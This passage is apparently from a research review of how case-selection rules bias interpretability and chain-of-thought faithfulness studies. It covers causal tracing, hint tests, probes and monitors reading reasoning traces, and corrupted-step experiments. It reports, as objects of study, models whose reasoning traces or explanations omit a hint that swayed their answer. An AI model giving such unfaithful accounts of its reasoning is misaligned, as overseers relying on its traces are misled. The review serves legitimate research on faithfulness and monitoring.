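Even a perfect estimate of p applies only to the settings used to measure it. Kübler and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.3 for their screen because it made about 20% of answers change from run to run. At temperature zero, hardly any would have changed, so almost every question would have looked either always solved or never solved. The number of mixed-outcome problems in a benchmark therefore depends partly on the settings the experimenter chooses.

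An answer cut off by the token limit usually counts as a failure, so *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats the success rate as a function of the token budget. For Chakma and colleagues' main model, raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens made little difference to which problems counted as hard. The two sets of hard problems agreed about as well as sets from two runs at the same limit. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, 79% of rollouts under their limit contained no readable answer, and 66% of problems counted as hard. Those labels mostly reflected the limit, so Chakma and colleagues didn't count that model as evidence for their method.

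Small changes in wording can also move problems across a cut-off. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), making prompts more polite lowered accuracy by a relative 2% for GPT-5-nano and a relative 19% for Gemma-2-2B. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds that adding irrelevant made-up words to prompts raises or lowers accuracy on some questions by more than 20 points, even though average accuracy usually stays almost the same. A question that the model solves 80% of the time could enter the 25–75% band after such a change, and one at 70% could leave it. Researchers who screen problems with one prompt and run the experiment with another should therefore screen again with the second prompt.

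## Studies that keep only correct answers or only changed answers

Many studies of circuits and fact recall keep only correct answers, and many tests of faithfulness keep only answers that a hint changed. Neither selection rule requires estimating the model's success rate.

### Why circuit studies discard wrong answers

The reason is easiest to see in experiments that copy one piece of information from one input to another. Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition as an example. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1, and then adding the tens. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If experimenters take the activations that represent whether there is a carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 and copy them into its run on 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. An answer of 32 is evidence that they have found where the model stores the carry.

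If the model normally answers 41 to 17 + 25, a test result other than 32 could mean that the theory is wrong or that the model is bad at this sum. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) drop wrong answers to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task.

The same thinking has long influenced which tasks researchers choose. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the Mary-and-John task in their work on GPT-2 Small, and it became popular with researchers because even small models do well on it.

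MIB's filter also requires correct answers to the altered inputs, so it can remove many examples that the model gets right in their original form. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all of the benchmark's simple object-colour questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 52% when Mueller and colleagues replaced the option labels A to D with random letters. A filter that includes this alteration therefore removes at least 48% of the questions. A mechanism found on the remaining questions may depend on whatever lets the model answer correctly with unfamiliar labels.

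The number of examples removed also depends on how researchers score an answer. Llama-3.1 8B writes the correct name in 71% of the Mary-and-John sentences, but it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in nearly all of them. A filter based on what the model writes would discard 29% of the sentences, while one that compares the two names' probabilities would discard almost none.

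In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition based on MIB. They say they also filter whole tasks, focusing on pairs of model and task where accuracy is at least 75%. However, their results include Gemma-2 2B on addition, where its accuracy is 65%, so they don't seem to have applied the threshold everywhere.

Even among correct answers, a proposed mechanism may fit only some cases. Copying the carry in Llama-3.1 8B produced the predicted sum 65% of the time with the best baseline method and layer. The researchers may have looked in the wrong place, or the model may carry the one on some sums and use another method on the rest.

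### Correct answers from different processes

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. A filter that keeps only correct answers keeps the completion in both cases. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the facts in a dataset and guesses the rest from names, and 40% of its guesses are correct. It then completes 58% of the prompts correctly, but only about half of those correct completions come from memory.

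Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for this problem in the data behind an influential 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Meng and colleagues had concluded that the middle layers of GPT-2 XL recall facts, based on 1,209 prompts that the model completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the completions might come from superficial cues: 335 from the wording of the prompt, 155 from a person's name, and 20 from both. Judging by Wikipedia page views, 365 prompts were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. Only about 478 prompts (40%) passed both checks.

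These checks show that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. They also can't detect lucky guesses, because the dataset has only one wording per fact. But some prompts were clearly unsuitable. One ended with "plays the sport of ice", which gives away "hockey" whoever the player is.

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets that separate four kinds of completion, and applied the 2022 study's method, causal tracing, to 1,000 examples of each. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject, which usually makes the model's original completion less likely. It then restores the original activations at one position and layer at a time. The more probability this recovers, the more important those activations are. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

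| Kind of completion | How examples qualify | Examples | Most important activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | The sentence continues with an ordinary word, not a name or number | 1,000 | Late layers, last word of the prompt |
| Guesswork | The subject is obscure, and the answer is among the model's top three for only one wording | 3,282 | Late layers, last word of the prompt |
| Heuristics | The subject is invented, but the model gives a consistent answer that matches a known cue | 8,352 | No single position stands out |
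| Exact recall | The subject is well known, and the answer is correct, consistent across wordings and free of known cues | 1,322 | Middle layers, end of the subject's name |

Only exact recall clearly reproduced the 2022 finding. Two Llama 2 models gave much the same results. In a second method, the researchers stopped the end of the prompt from drawing on the subject's name, and the completion's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text.

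Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork examples. The average again showed the middle-layer peak, although 67% of the examples were heuristic or guesswork, categories that don't clearly show it on their own. A researcher who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the model recalls a stored fact in most cases. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that the 2022 result came from such a mixture, and their exact-recall results support its account of how models retrieve memorised facts.

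Of the four categories, only exact recall requires a correct answer. The heuristic prompts are about invented subjects, so they have no correct answer. The categories also differ in how familiar the subjects are and how confident the model is. The main results use the completions with the highest probabilities in each category. Among the completions with the lowest probabilities, the last word of the prompt mattered more. Some of the contrast between categories may therefore come from confidence rather than from the type of process.

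### Sorting inputs by whether a mechanism explains them

Li and colleagues start from correct answers and ask which of them a proposed mechanism explains. They take pairs of inputs and copy the relevant activations from each input to the other. If the model gives the predicted answer both times, they link the pair. They then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and put the remaining inputs in a separate group.

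Their simplest test uses a version of GPT-2 Small that they trained to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They first hypothesized that one location in the model stores the final answer, and copying its activations from one input to another gave the predicted result about 78% of the time. Sorting the inputs produced one group in which "A and B" was false and another in which it was true. Copying within either group gave the predicted result, but copying between groups often did not, because the location stored only C.

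A short calculation shows how this produces a score near 78%. A, B and C are each true half the time, so if they are independent, "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs. Two random inputs belong to the same group with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. If the location stores C alone, copying gives the predicted answer every time within a group and half the time between groups. The expected score is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 81%. Here the score came from a wrong theory that happens to work on particular inputs, though it might be mistaken for evidence of a roughly correct theory with some noise.

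In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. It was right more than 98% of the time. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list, but only 24% of input pairs were linked. The well-explained group contained mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the poorly explained group contained mainly questions about the fourth to the ninth. The model also answers questions about the middle statements correctly, so it must rely at least partly on something other than this position signal. Keeping only correct answers could not have revealed the difference, since that removes less than 2% of the inputs.

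Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position by hand. Li and colleagues recovered it from the links alone, then tested it on new inputs. When they used a simple rule based on position to assign inputs to the well-explained group, copying gave the predicted answer for 90% of that group. The figure was 98% when they used a classifier based on the model's internal features instead.

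The third test looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. Copying it from one city to another gave the predicted answer only 14.3% of the time. Sorting produced a group of mostly English-speaking cities and a group of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each scoring about 98%, and a large remainder with very low scores.

Those 98% scores are weak evidence that the model stores language there. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after copying is still "English", so an intervention that did nothing would also succeed. Li and colleagues conclude that the activations don't represent language in general. The scores are also high partly by design, because the method searches for groups in which at least 98% of pairs match. This selects inputs because a mechanism explains them, so the number of inputs left out and the results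 on new inputs are more informative than the score within a group.

### Hint tests and the answers that change

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran hint tests like Young's and also scored only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option. If the answer stays the same, the hint may have had no effect, so a trace that doesn't mention it may be leaving nothing out.

Keeping only the questions where a hint changed the answer tends to select questions on which the model was unsure. Suppose a hint adds a fixed amount to the score of the hinted option. With greedy decoding, the answer changes only if the model's first choice was ahead of the hinted option by less than that amount.

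With random sampling, the effect is more gradual. Let q be the probability that the model chooses the hinted option without the hint, and suppose the hint multiplies the odds of that choice by nine. The probability with the hint is then 9q/(1 + 8q). A pair of runs counts as a switch if the run without the hint gives some other answer and the run with the hint gives the hinted one. If the runs are independent, this happens with probability (1 − q) × 9q/(1 + 8q).

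| Probability of hinted option without the hint | Probability with the hint | Chance that the pair counts as a switch | Equivalent share of switches from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 56% |
| 80% | 97% | 19% | 82% |

Switches are most common at q = 25%. If the model solves a question 99% of the time, any wrong option has a probability of at most 1%, so at most about 8% of that question's pairs show a switch. Questions that the model very confidently gets wrong also produce few switches, whether or not the hint points to its usual answer. The selected cases therefore come mainly from questions on which the model already gave the hinted option a moderate probability.

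The last column compares this with two runs that both lack the hint. At q = 25%, the second run would switch to the hinted option in about 19% of pairs, a third as often as with the hint. Some traces counted as unfaithful may therefore omit a hint that didn't affect the answer. Sampling each question many times in both conditions, as Macar and colleagues did, greatly reduces this problem.

A stronger hint changes the answer on more questions, so the questions with changed answers are a less unusual set. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Over 2,116 multiple-choice questions, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, from about 22% to almost 90%. These figures measure the hint's average effect on all the questions, not just those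 on which the answer changed.

Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen the option. In three of the four models, the explanation credited the expert in at most 1.8% of items, and in the fourth it did so in 6.4%. The models wrote these explanations after answering, so the figures don't show how often a reasoning trace would mention the hint. They also don't show how often the hint influenced the computation behind an explanation, since, as Eftekharizadeh points out, it could do so without appearing in the text.

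Economists face a similar limit when they estimate a treatment's effect using an instrument, which is something that changes who gets the treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose a lottery offers some people a place on a training course. Some people would take the course whether or not they won, some would never take it, and others, called compliers, would take it only if they won. If nobody would take it only if they lost, comparing winners with losers shows the course's average effect only on compliers, because the lottery doesn't change whether anyone else takes the course.

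In a hint test, the hint corresponds to the lottery and the hinted answer to the course. The faithfulness rate describes only the compliers, which are the questions where the hint makes the model switch to the hinted answer. A stronger hint or a different model would have different compliers. If traces mention a hint in 30% of switches, the rate could be higher or lower on questions where the model keeps its answer under that hint but would switch under a stronger one.

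Hint tests have an advantage over the lottery because researchers can run a model on the same question with and without a hint, while economists can't observe the same person both winning and losing. Researchers can also read the traces where the answer didn't change. The model may discuss the hint and reject it in these traces, and counting such mentions would help show whether the cases where it did change its answer are typical.

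### Selection rules in 18 papers

Pan and Pan examined 18 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the faithfulness of reasoning traces and related tests, and recorded which cases counted towards each result. They chose the papers to compare methods, so the review doesn't show how common each rule for selecting cases is.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) kept only correct answers when they looked for shortcuts in solutions to Putnam competition problems, but not when they compared answers to paired questions. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues kept only correct answers for an extra analysis of step importance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Their main experiment, on MATH, balanced correct and incorrect traces, so the two analyses of step importance describe differently selected sets of traces.

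Other papers select by behaviour. Tutek and colleagues (2025) kept questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, whether or not that answer was right. Among the 2026 papers, Jia and colleagues checked whether traces mentioned a wrong hint in cases chosen by the model's behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a test set from responses that were correct without help and responses that followed a wrong hint. Mittal and Arike began with reasoning in which human labellers had approved every step, then introduced errors.

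In some papers, the filter applies only to training data or examples. Keheng Wang and colleagues (2023) trained on reasoning that led to correct answers but measured success on a full test set. Several others, including Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), averaged their main measures over all the traces they collected.

| Cases kept | Defence of the rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The model must perform a task before anyone can explain how it does so | The answers may come from several processes, and the model's errors from others |
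| Same answer with and without reasoning | Both conditions start from the same answer, so later changes are easier to interpret | The rule excludes questions on which reasoning changed the answer, where it may matter most |
| Answers that switched to the hint | The hint probably influenced the answer | The result describes questions on which this hint could sway this model |
| Reasoning with every step approved | The researchers know which errors they added | Errors that models make by themselves may be harder to detect |

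Keeping only correct answers can conflict with keeping only answers that switched to the hint. If every hint points to a wrong option, every such answer is wrong, so a study that applied both rules would have no cases left.

Pan and Pan recommend that researchers state which cases a score covers and, where possible, report it both for correct answers and for all answers. In their arithmetic experiments, the two scores differed by up to 7.4 points. A hint test could likewise report how often traces mention the hint, both among all hinted runs and among runs where the answer switched. A low rate over all runs wouldn't necessarily mean the traces are unfaithful, because a trace isn't unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect.

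## Whether the findings hold on problems a model almost always solves

A filter that keeps only mixed-outcome problems discards every problem the model nearly always solves, and these can be the majority of an easy benchmark. Several studies from 2026 kept them, and most found that written reasoning influences the answer less on easier benchmarks. This suggests that results like those of Bogdan and colleagues don't carry over to these problems.

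There are three possible reasons for this. The model may use a different mechanism on easy problems, such as recalling the answer and then writing out reasoning it doesn't need. It may use the same mechanism but succeed so often that the p(1 − p) limit leaves little room for any step to change the outcome. Or the easy and hard benchmarks may differ in something besides difficulty, such as subject, answer format or how much similar material the model saw in training. If only the second reason applies, the model could still be using the mechanism found on mixed-outcome problems when it solves easy ones.

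### Steps that change the answer

For *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, researchers generated ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems with three sizes of Qwen3. They mostly left the models' thinking mode off because it makes reasoning several times longer. After every step, they ran 50 rollouts and recorded the share that reached the same final answer as the original response. They called a step consequential if it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points.

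Fifty rollouts are too few to detect a 10-point change between two neighbouring steps. The smallest change they can reliably detect is about 28 points. The researchers therefore looked for places where the share moved from one steady level to another, and pooled the rollouts from all the steps at each level. They counted a step only if the change was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points and they could locate it at that one step. When they split the rollouts in half, 97% to 99% of the steps they found in one half passed the same test in the other.

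Consequential steps are rare by this definition. They make up about 2% of steps for the smallest model with thinking off. Nearly every response to an AIME problem contained at least one, but this was less common on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

This drop would occur even if the steps served the same function on every benchmark. A jump of more than 10 points in the chance of success must start or end below 90%. At least a tenth of the responses that fall below 90% go on to fail. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, at most 10% of its responses can therefore fall that low, so at most 10% can contain a consequential step. At a success rate of 95%, the limit is 50%.

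The researchers also sorted the steps by type, which allows a rough check on the claim that plans and doubts matter most. With thinking on, expressions of doubt were the type most often consequential in correct responses on both AIME sets they tested, but on GSM8K calculations were. The ranking may therefore change on easy problems, but correct GSM8K responses contain so few consequential steps that a handful could decide the order.

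On GSM8K, most of the consequential steps led towards wrong answers, and they were often doubts or calculations. Arithmetic also partly explains why most led towards wrong answers. The chance of success starts high on an easy problem, so it can fall much further in a wrong response than it can rise in a correct one.

With thinking off, only 1% to 3% of wrong responses were likely to reach their final answer at every step from the first, compared with 12.4% with thinking on. With thinking on, 59% of wrong responses drifted towards their wrong answer over many steps, and a single step accounted for most of the shift in only 24%. With thinking off, a single sudden step was more common, at 48% to 56%.

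With thinking switched on, success also became likely earlier. A correct answer was more likely than not at every step in 24% of the smallest model's responses without thinking and 61% with it. The 61% is probably too high, because the researchers had dropped thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about 19% of the total, and long responses tend to fail more often. Even if none of the dropped responses had qualified, the share would be about 49%.

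The researchers conclude that thinking helps by "ensuring more problems are effectively solved before the response begins". The rollouts don't show this, because each one includes all the reasoning the model writes after the first step. When they discuss logical expressions, the researchers point out that a strong model may still need a step that has no measured effect.

One of their experiments kept the questions the same and changed how predictable the answer was. They asked Qwen3-1.7B for verdicts on 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing posts where readers had most clearly condemned the poster. They then added a remark that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The share of verdicts in the poster's favour rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

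Two of the three explanations could account for that fall. The remark may have made the verdict nearly certain while the model reasoned much as before, or it may have given the model an opinion to copy. Differences between benchmarks can't explain the fall, because the posts were the same both times.

### Answers that a probe can read early

If a model can already give its final answer before writing any reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning to produce that answer. Such an early answer is better evidence of a different mechanism than a lack of consequential steps is. Boppana and colleagues looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and a corrected version of MMLU.

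At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final choice using a probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either named an option or replied that it was too early to tell. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates.

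Their gap measure compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. It is near zero if both rise together, and large if the monitor's accuracy rises while the probe's stays level.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
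| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1 the gap almost disappears on GPQA-Diamond, the harder benchmark, but for GPT-OSS it only halves. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU alone, and DeepSeek-R1's probe was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond (68%, compared with 88% on MMLU), which could have distorted the comparison. But forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, show the same pattern.

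These results show that the two models can answer many MMLU questions without written reasoning, but not that they can do so because the questions are easy. Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several linked steps. A model could find either kind of question easy or hard.

Comparing models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions removes this difference between benchmarks. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion version and 88% for the full model. The timing therefore depends on the model as well as the questions. But a larger model may have memorised more facts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the success rate either.

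Boppana and colleagues also examined backtracking, which bears on the finding that doubts are among the most influential sentences. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe assigned the final answer at least 90% confidence from start to finish. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

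According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift, but in these figures they are still about half as common in the confident traces. The probe's reading never moved far in those traces, so the model's expressions of doubt had little visible effect on it. A researcher who studied only uncertain traces would miss these cases and could overestimate how often doubt has an effect.

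Even in the other traces, it is unclear whether reconsiderations tend to follow shifts in the probe. On MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift in DeepSeek-R1's probe as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond they were not. The results also depended substantially on the size of shift and length of text that Boppana and colleagues chose to count.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon object to this kind of evidence because a probe may be detecting the option the model is about to mention, not one it has settled on. They tested this on invented logic puzzles with several candidate answers. In correct solutions, they probed the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, one probe predicted the next candidate mentioned 96.6% of the time, while another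 predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

They then tried conditions closer to those of Boppana and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on MMLU questions and a probe that could use the whole trace so far. Here the final answer was easier to predict than the next mention. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 points for the final answer and 23 points for the next mention. Even before the trace had referred to any option, the probe beat that baseline by 40 points for the final answer.

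The objection therefore doesn't explain away the early answers on MMLU, but it leaves open whether an early answer is final or later reasoning could still change it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in arithmetic where the answer could still change. Models could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, but they were less accurate when forced to answer partway through their reasoning. Forced answers became consistently correct only near the end of the trace.

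The puzzles used by Han and colleagues also suggest that a model can solve easy problems without settling on an answer early. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them, yet a probe could predict its final answer no better than chance from the prompt or halfway through the reasoning. The probe may have missed information stored in another form, but the result is what we would expect if the model needs its written reasoning and almost never makes a mistake in it.

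In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that when a model settled on its answer depended more on the model than on the benchmark. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and located the sentence that raised its confidence most, which usually marked the change to a stable final answer. Across four benchmarks, from MATH-500 to AIME 2025, this sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way for GPT-OSS 20B.

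This seems to conflict with the strong effect of difficulty that Boppana and colleagues report. The two studies may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues removed the easiest questions for each model, by dropping every trace in which the model could answer correctly without any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues kept such cases, which are probably common on MMLU.

### Answers after a corrupted step

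In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct answers with at least three reasoning steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

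The p(1 − p) limit doesn't apply here, because the model didn't write the false step. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

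Jia and Mu conclude that as a task gets harder for a model, its written reasoning goes from having no real effect on the answer to being needed for it. The low figure for Gemma on GSM8K is evidence against the idea that easy problems differ only in leaving no room for the answer to change, because there was plenty of room and the answer still rarely changed.

Jia and Mu's test shows whether an error in one step persists, but not whether the model could have answered without writing out any reasoning. The model kept writing after the corrupted step, so it could rework the calculation from the question. For example, if the question says someone buys three apples and the corrupted step says seven, the model can go back to the question and use three.

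Ordinary accuracy doesn't fully account for the differences either. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH have similar accuracies, 55% and 58%, but corrupted steps led to wrong answers in 12.4% of Llama's continuations and 40.9% of Gemma's. These are different models, but the comparison suggests the benchmarks differ in some other way that matters.

Jia and Mu had used different kinds of corruption on different benchmarks, so they ran a matched comparison on Gemma. They put false statements into GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic task.

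| Kind of corruption | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of corruption did more damage on the harder task, so using different kinds of corruption didn't fully explain the original difference. Changing a number by one did about as much damage as more than doubling it. But the large effect of changed numbers was specific to multistep arithmetic. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, changed numbers led to wrong answers in only 18.9% and 16.2% of continuations.

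In a statistical model fitted to 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of corruption for 0.8%. "Difficulty" here is a ranking of four groups of tasks, with GSM8K at one end and multistep arithmetic at the other. The 98.8% therefore includes the effects of every difference between these groups, such as subject, format and training exposure.

Jia and Mu regard the spread within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have four options and they corrupted the answers in the same ways. Across 29 subjects, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The global facts figure comes from only 54 continuations, but college mathematics was almost as high at 52.2%. Because the answer format was the same throughout, it can't have caused the spread, but subject or training exposure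 could have.

### How much of the difference comes from keeping correct answers?

Jia and Mu report no control in which a model continues from an uncorrupted step. They used greedy decoding, so rerunning the original text would nearly always reproduce the original answer. A harmless rewording of the same step would be a more useful control, because it would change the model's input without introducing an error.

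Such a control matters because Jia and Mu kept only answers that were correct the first time. On a hard benchmark, more of these are lucky successes that any disturbance could undo, another case of regression to the mean. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the filter discards more of BBH than of GSM8K and probably selects too many questions at the edge of the model's ability. They argue that their comparisons within MMLU, and between MMLU and BBH, are safe because the filter biases every difficulty level in the same direction. But the bias can be much larger at one level than another, which is enough to create a trend.

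A simple bound shows how large the bias could be. If a disturbance makes the model answer each question again from scratch, its failure rate on questions it first got right could be as high as its ordinary error rate, and would equal it if all the questions were equally hard.

For Gemma, the limits are 13.5% on GSM8K, 25.2% on MMLU and 42.1% on BBH. The observed figures are all lower, at 3.9%, 22.3% and 40.9%, so unstable answers could in principle produce the whole trend without the model ever following a false step. The rates within MMLU are close to the limits too. Gemma ordinarily gets 7% of high-school psychology questions and 31% of high-school chemistry questions wrong, and after corruption the figures were 7.5% and 30.6%.

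This extreme case is unlikely, since questions on one benchmark are never all equally hard. Jia and Mu's results also show that the content of the false step matters. On MMLU, steps that confidently asserted a wrong answer led to wrong final answers 31.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for steps that contradicted a premise. Both kinds of step interrupt the reasoning at the same points, so the two rates should be about the same if interruption alone caused the errors.

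On BBH, the corresponding figures were 43.8% and 32.4%, so the confident claim did only 11.4 points more damage than the contradicted premise, compared with 22.5 points more on MMLU. If the contradicted premise roughly measures the effect of disturbing the model, most of the increase in damage from MMLU to BBH comes from greater instability rather than a stronger tendency to believe the false claim. This is only a rough substitute for the missing control, because a contradicted premise is itself misleading.

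Scoring errors also inflated the BBH figure. Two people checked 500 continuations and found that 14 of 35 supposed BBH errors in one part of the sample were correct answers that the software had misread. In a small random sample, they counted 6 wrong answers in 25 on BBH, where the software had counted 11. They found 4 in 27 on MMLU and none in 8 on GSM8K. The benchmarks stayed in the same order, but the difference between MMLU and BBH was much smaller.

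The reasoning-trained DeepSeek model doesn't fit the pattern. It seldom followed a corrupted step on any benchmark, and it did so less on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work during training, and they note that they used only its longer MMLU answers, which may have changed the mix of questions. It could also matter that they altered the numbered steps the model writes after it has finished thinking, when it may already have worked out the answer.

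Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to AIME problems, before or after the sentence at which the answer became stable. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before that sentence and in 95% if they came after it. Even on hard problems, then, reasoning can seem not to affect the answer if the corruption comes late enough.

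### A test within one dataset

To separate the three explanations, a researcher could group problems from one dataset by one model's success rate on each, then apply the same measure to every group. The groups might be 25–75%, 75–95%, 95–99% and above 99%, with similar topics and trace lengths in each. The attempts used to group the problems should be separate from those used to measure them. In the top groups, the researcher would need hundreds of attempts per problem to tell a success rate of 98% from one above 99%.

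The measure must also be able to take large values when the model nearly always succeeds. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* includes a formula that shows how the usual measure falls short. Let π be the probability that the model writes a particular step at some point, Q(a) the chance of success after that step, and Q(other) the average chance after any other step. The chance of success before the step is V = πQ(a) + (1 − π)Q(other), so the step's usual effect is

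Q(a) − V = (1 − π) × [Q(a) − Q(other)]

Suppose a model writes a crucial step 95% of the time, and its chance of success is 97% with the step and 57% with an alternative. The difference is 40 points, but the usual measure gives an effect of only 2 points. Dividing by 1 − π, where π is the probability that the model writes the step (here 0.95), recovers the 40 points. The researchers proved this relation but didn't test the corrected measure, partly because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different. Collecting 100 alternatives to such a step would also take about 2,000 samples, and the corrected measure can't be used on a step that the model always writes.

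An experimenter can instead plant an altered value with a known consequence, as Pan and Pan did in their arithmetic tasks. In the proposed test, the experimenter would put the altered value into the model's own trace and measure how often the final answer follows from it. A harmless rewording would serve as the control. The experimenter should also have the model solve the altered problem from scratch, since it might fail to reach the new answer only because the new calculation is harder.

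| Explanation | Within one dataset, as the success rate rises | Between datasets, at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanism on easy problems | The model follows planted changes less often | Little difference |
| Same mechanism, with no room to change the outcome | The model follows them about as often | Little difference |
| Benchmarks differ in subject, format or training exposure | The model follows them about as often | Clear difference |

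More than one explanation could be true, in which case the results would be a mixture of these patterns.

No study seems to have run this test in full, but two have looked at difficulty within a single dataset. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted one step at a time from four models' solutions to MATH-500 problems, then had a judge model produce an answer from what was left. At each of the dataset's five difficulty levels, more than 90% of the steps could be deleted this way without changing the answer. The steps that did matter were scattered across intermediate levels, not concentrated at the hardest one.

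Unlike the comparisons between benchmarks, this result doesn't suggest that steps matter more on harder problems. However, the difficulty levels come from the dataset and don't measure any model's success rate. The judge could also often fill in a missing step from the ones around it, which would hide a difference between levels.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, come closest to using a measure that accuracy doesn't limit. They treated a model's changing activations as a path and measured the path's directness, the straight-line distance between its ends divided by its length. They used 500 problems from each of three areas (competitive programming, mathematics and logic) and estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models.

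Harder problems produce longer traces, and longer paths tend to be less direct whatever the model is doing. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore removed the part of directness that trace length could predict. After this correction, harder programming problems had more direct paths in six reasoning-trained models, with a median rank correlation of 0.41. The ordinary models they were paired with showed almost no relationship (−0.04). In logic, the correlations were 0.26 for the reasoning-trained models and 0.24 for the ordinary ones.

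These results suggest that the models' processing changes with difficulty even within one dataset. Neither a lack of room to change the outcome nor a difference between benchmarks would explain that. But we can't tell from the shape of a path whether a model relies on its written steps, and a problem that is hard for 32 models on average may be easy for one of them. The relationship was weakest in mathematics, the subject of Bogdan and colleagues' main experiments, where the median correlations were 0.05 for the reasoning-trained models and −0.11 for the others.

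## Whether the findings hold on problems a model never solves

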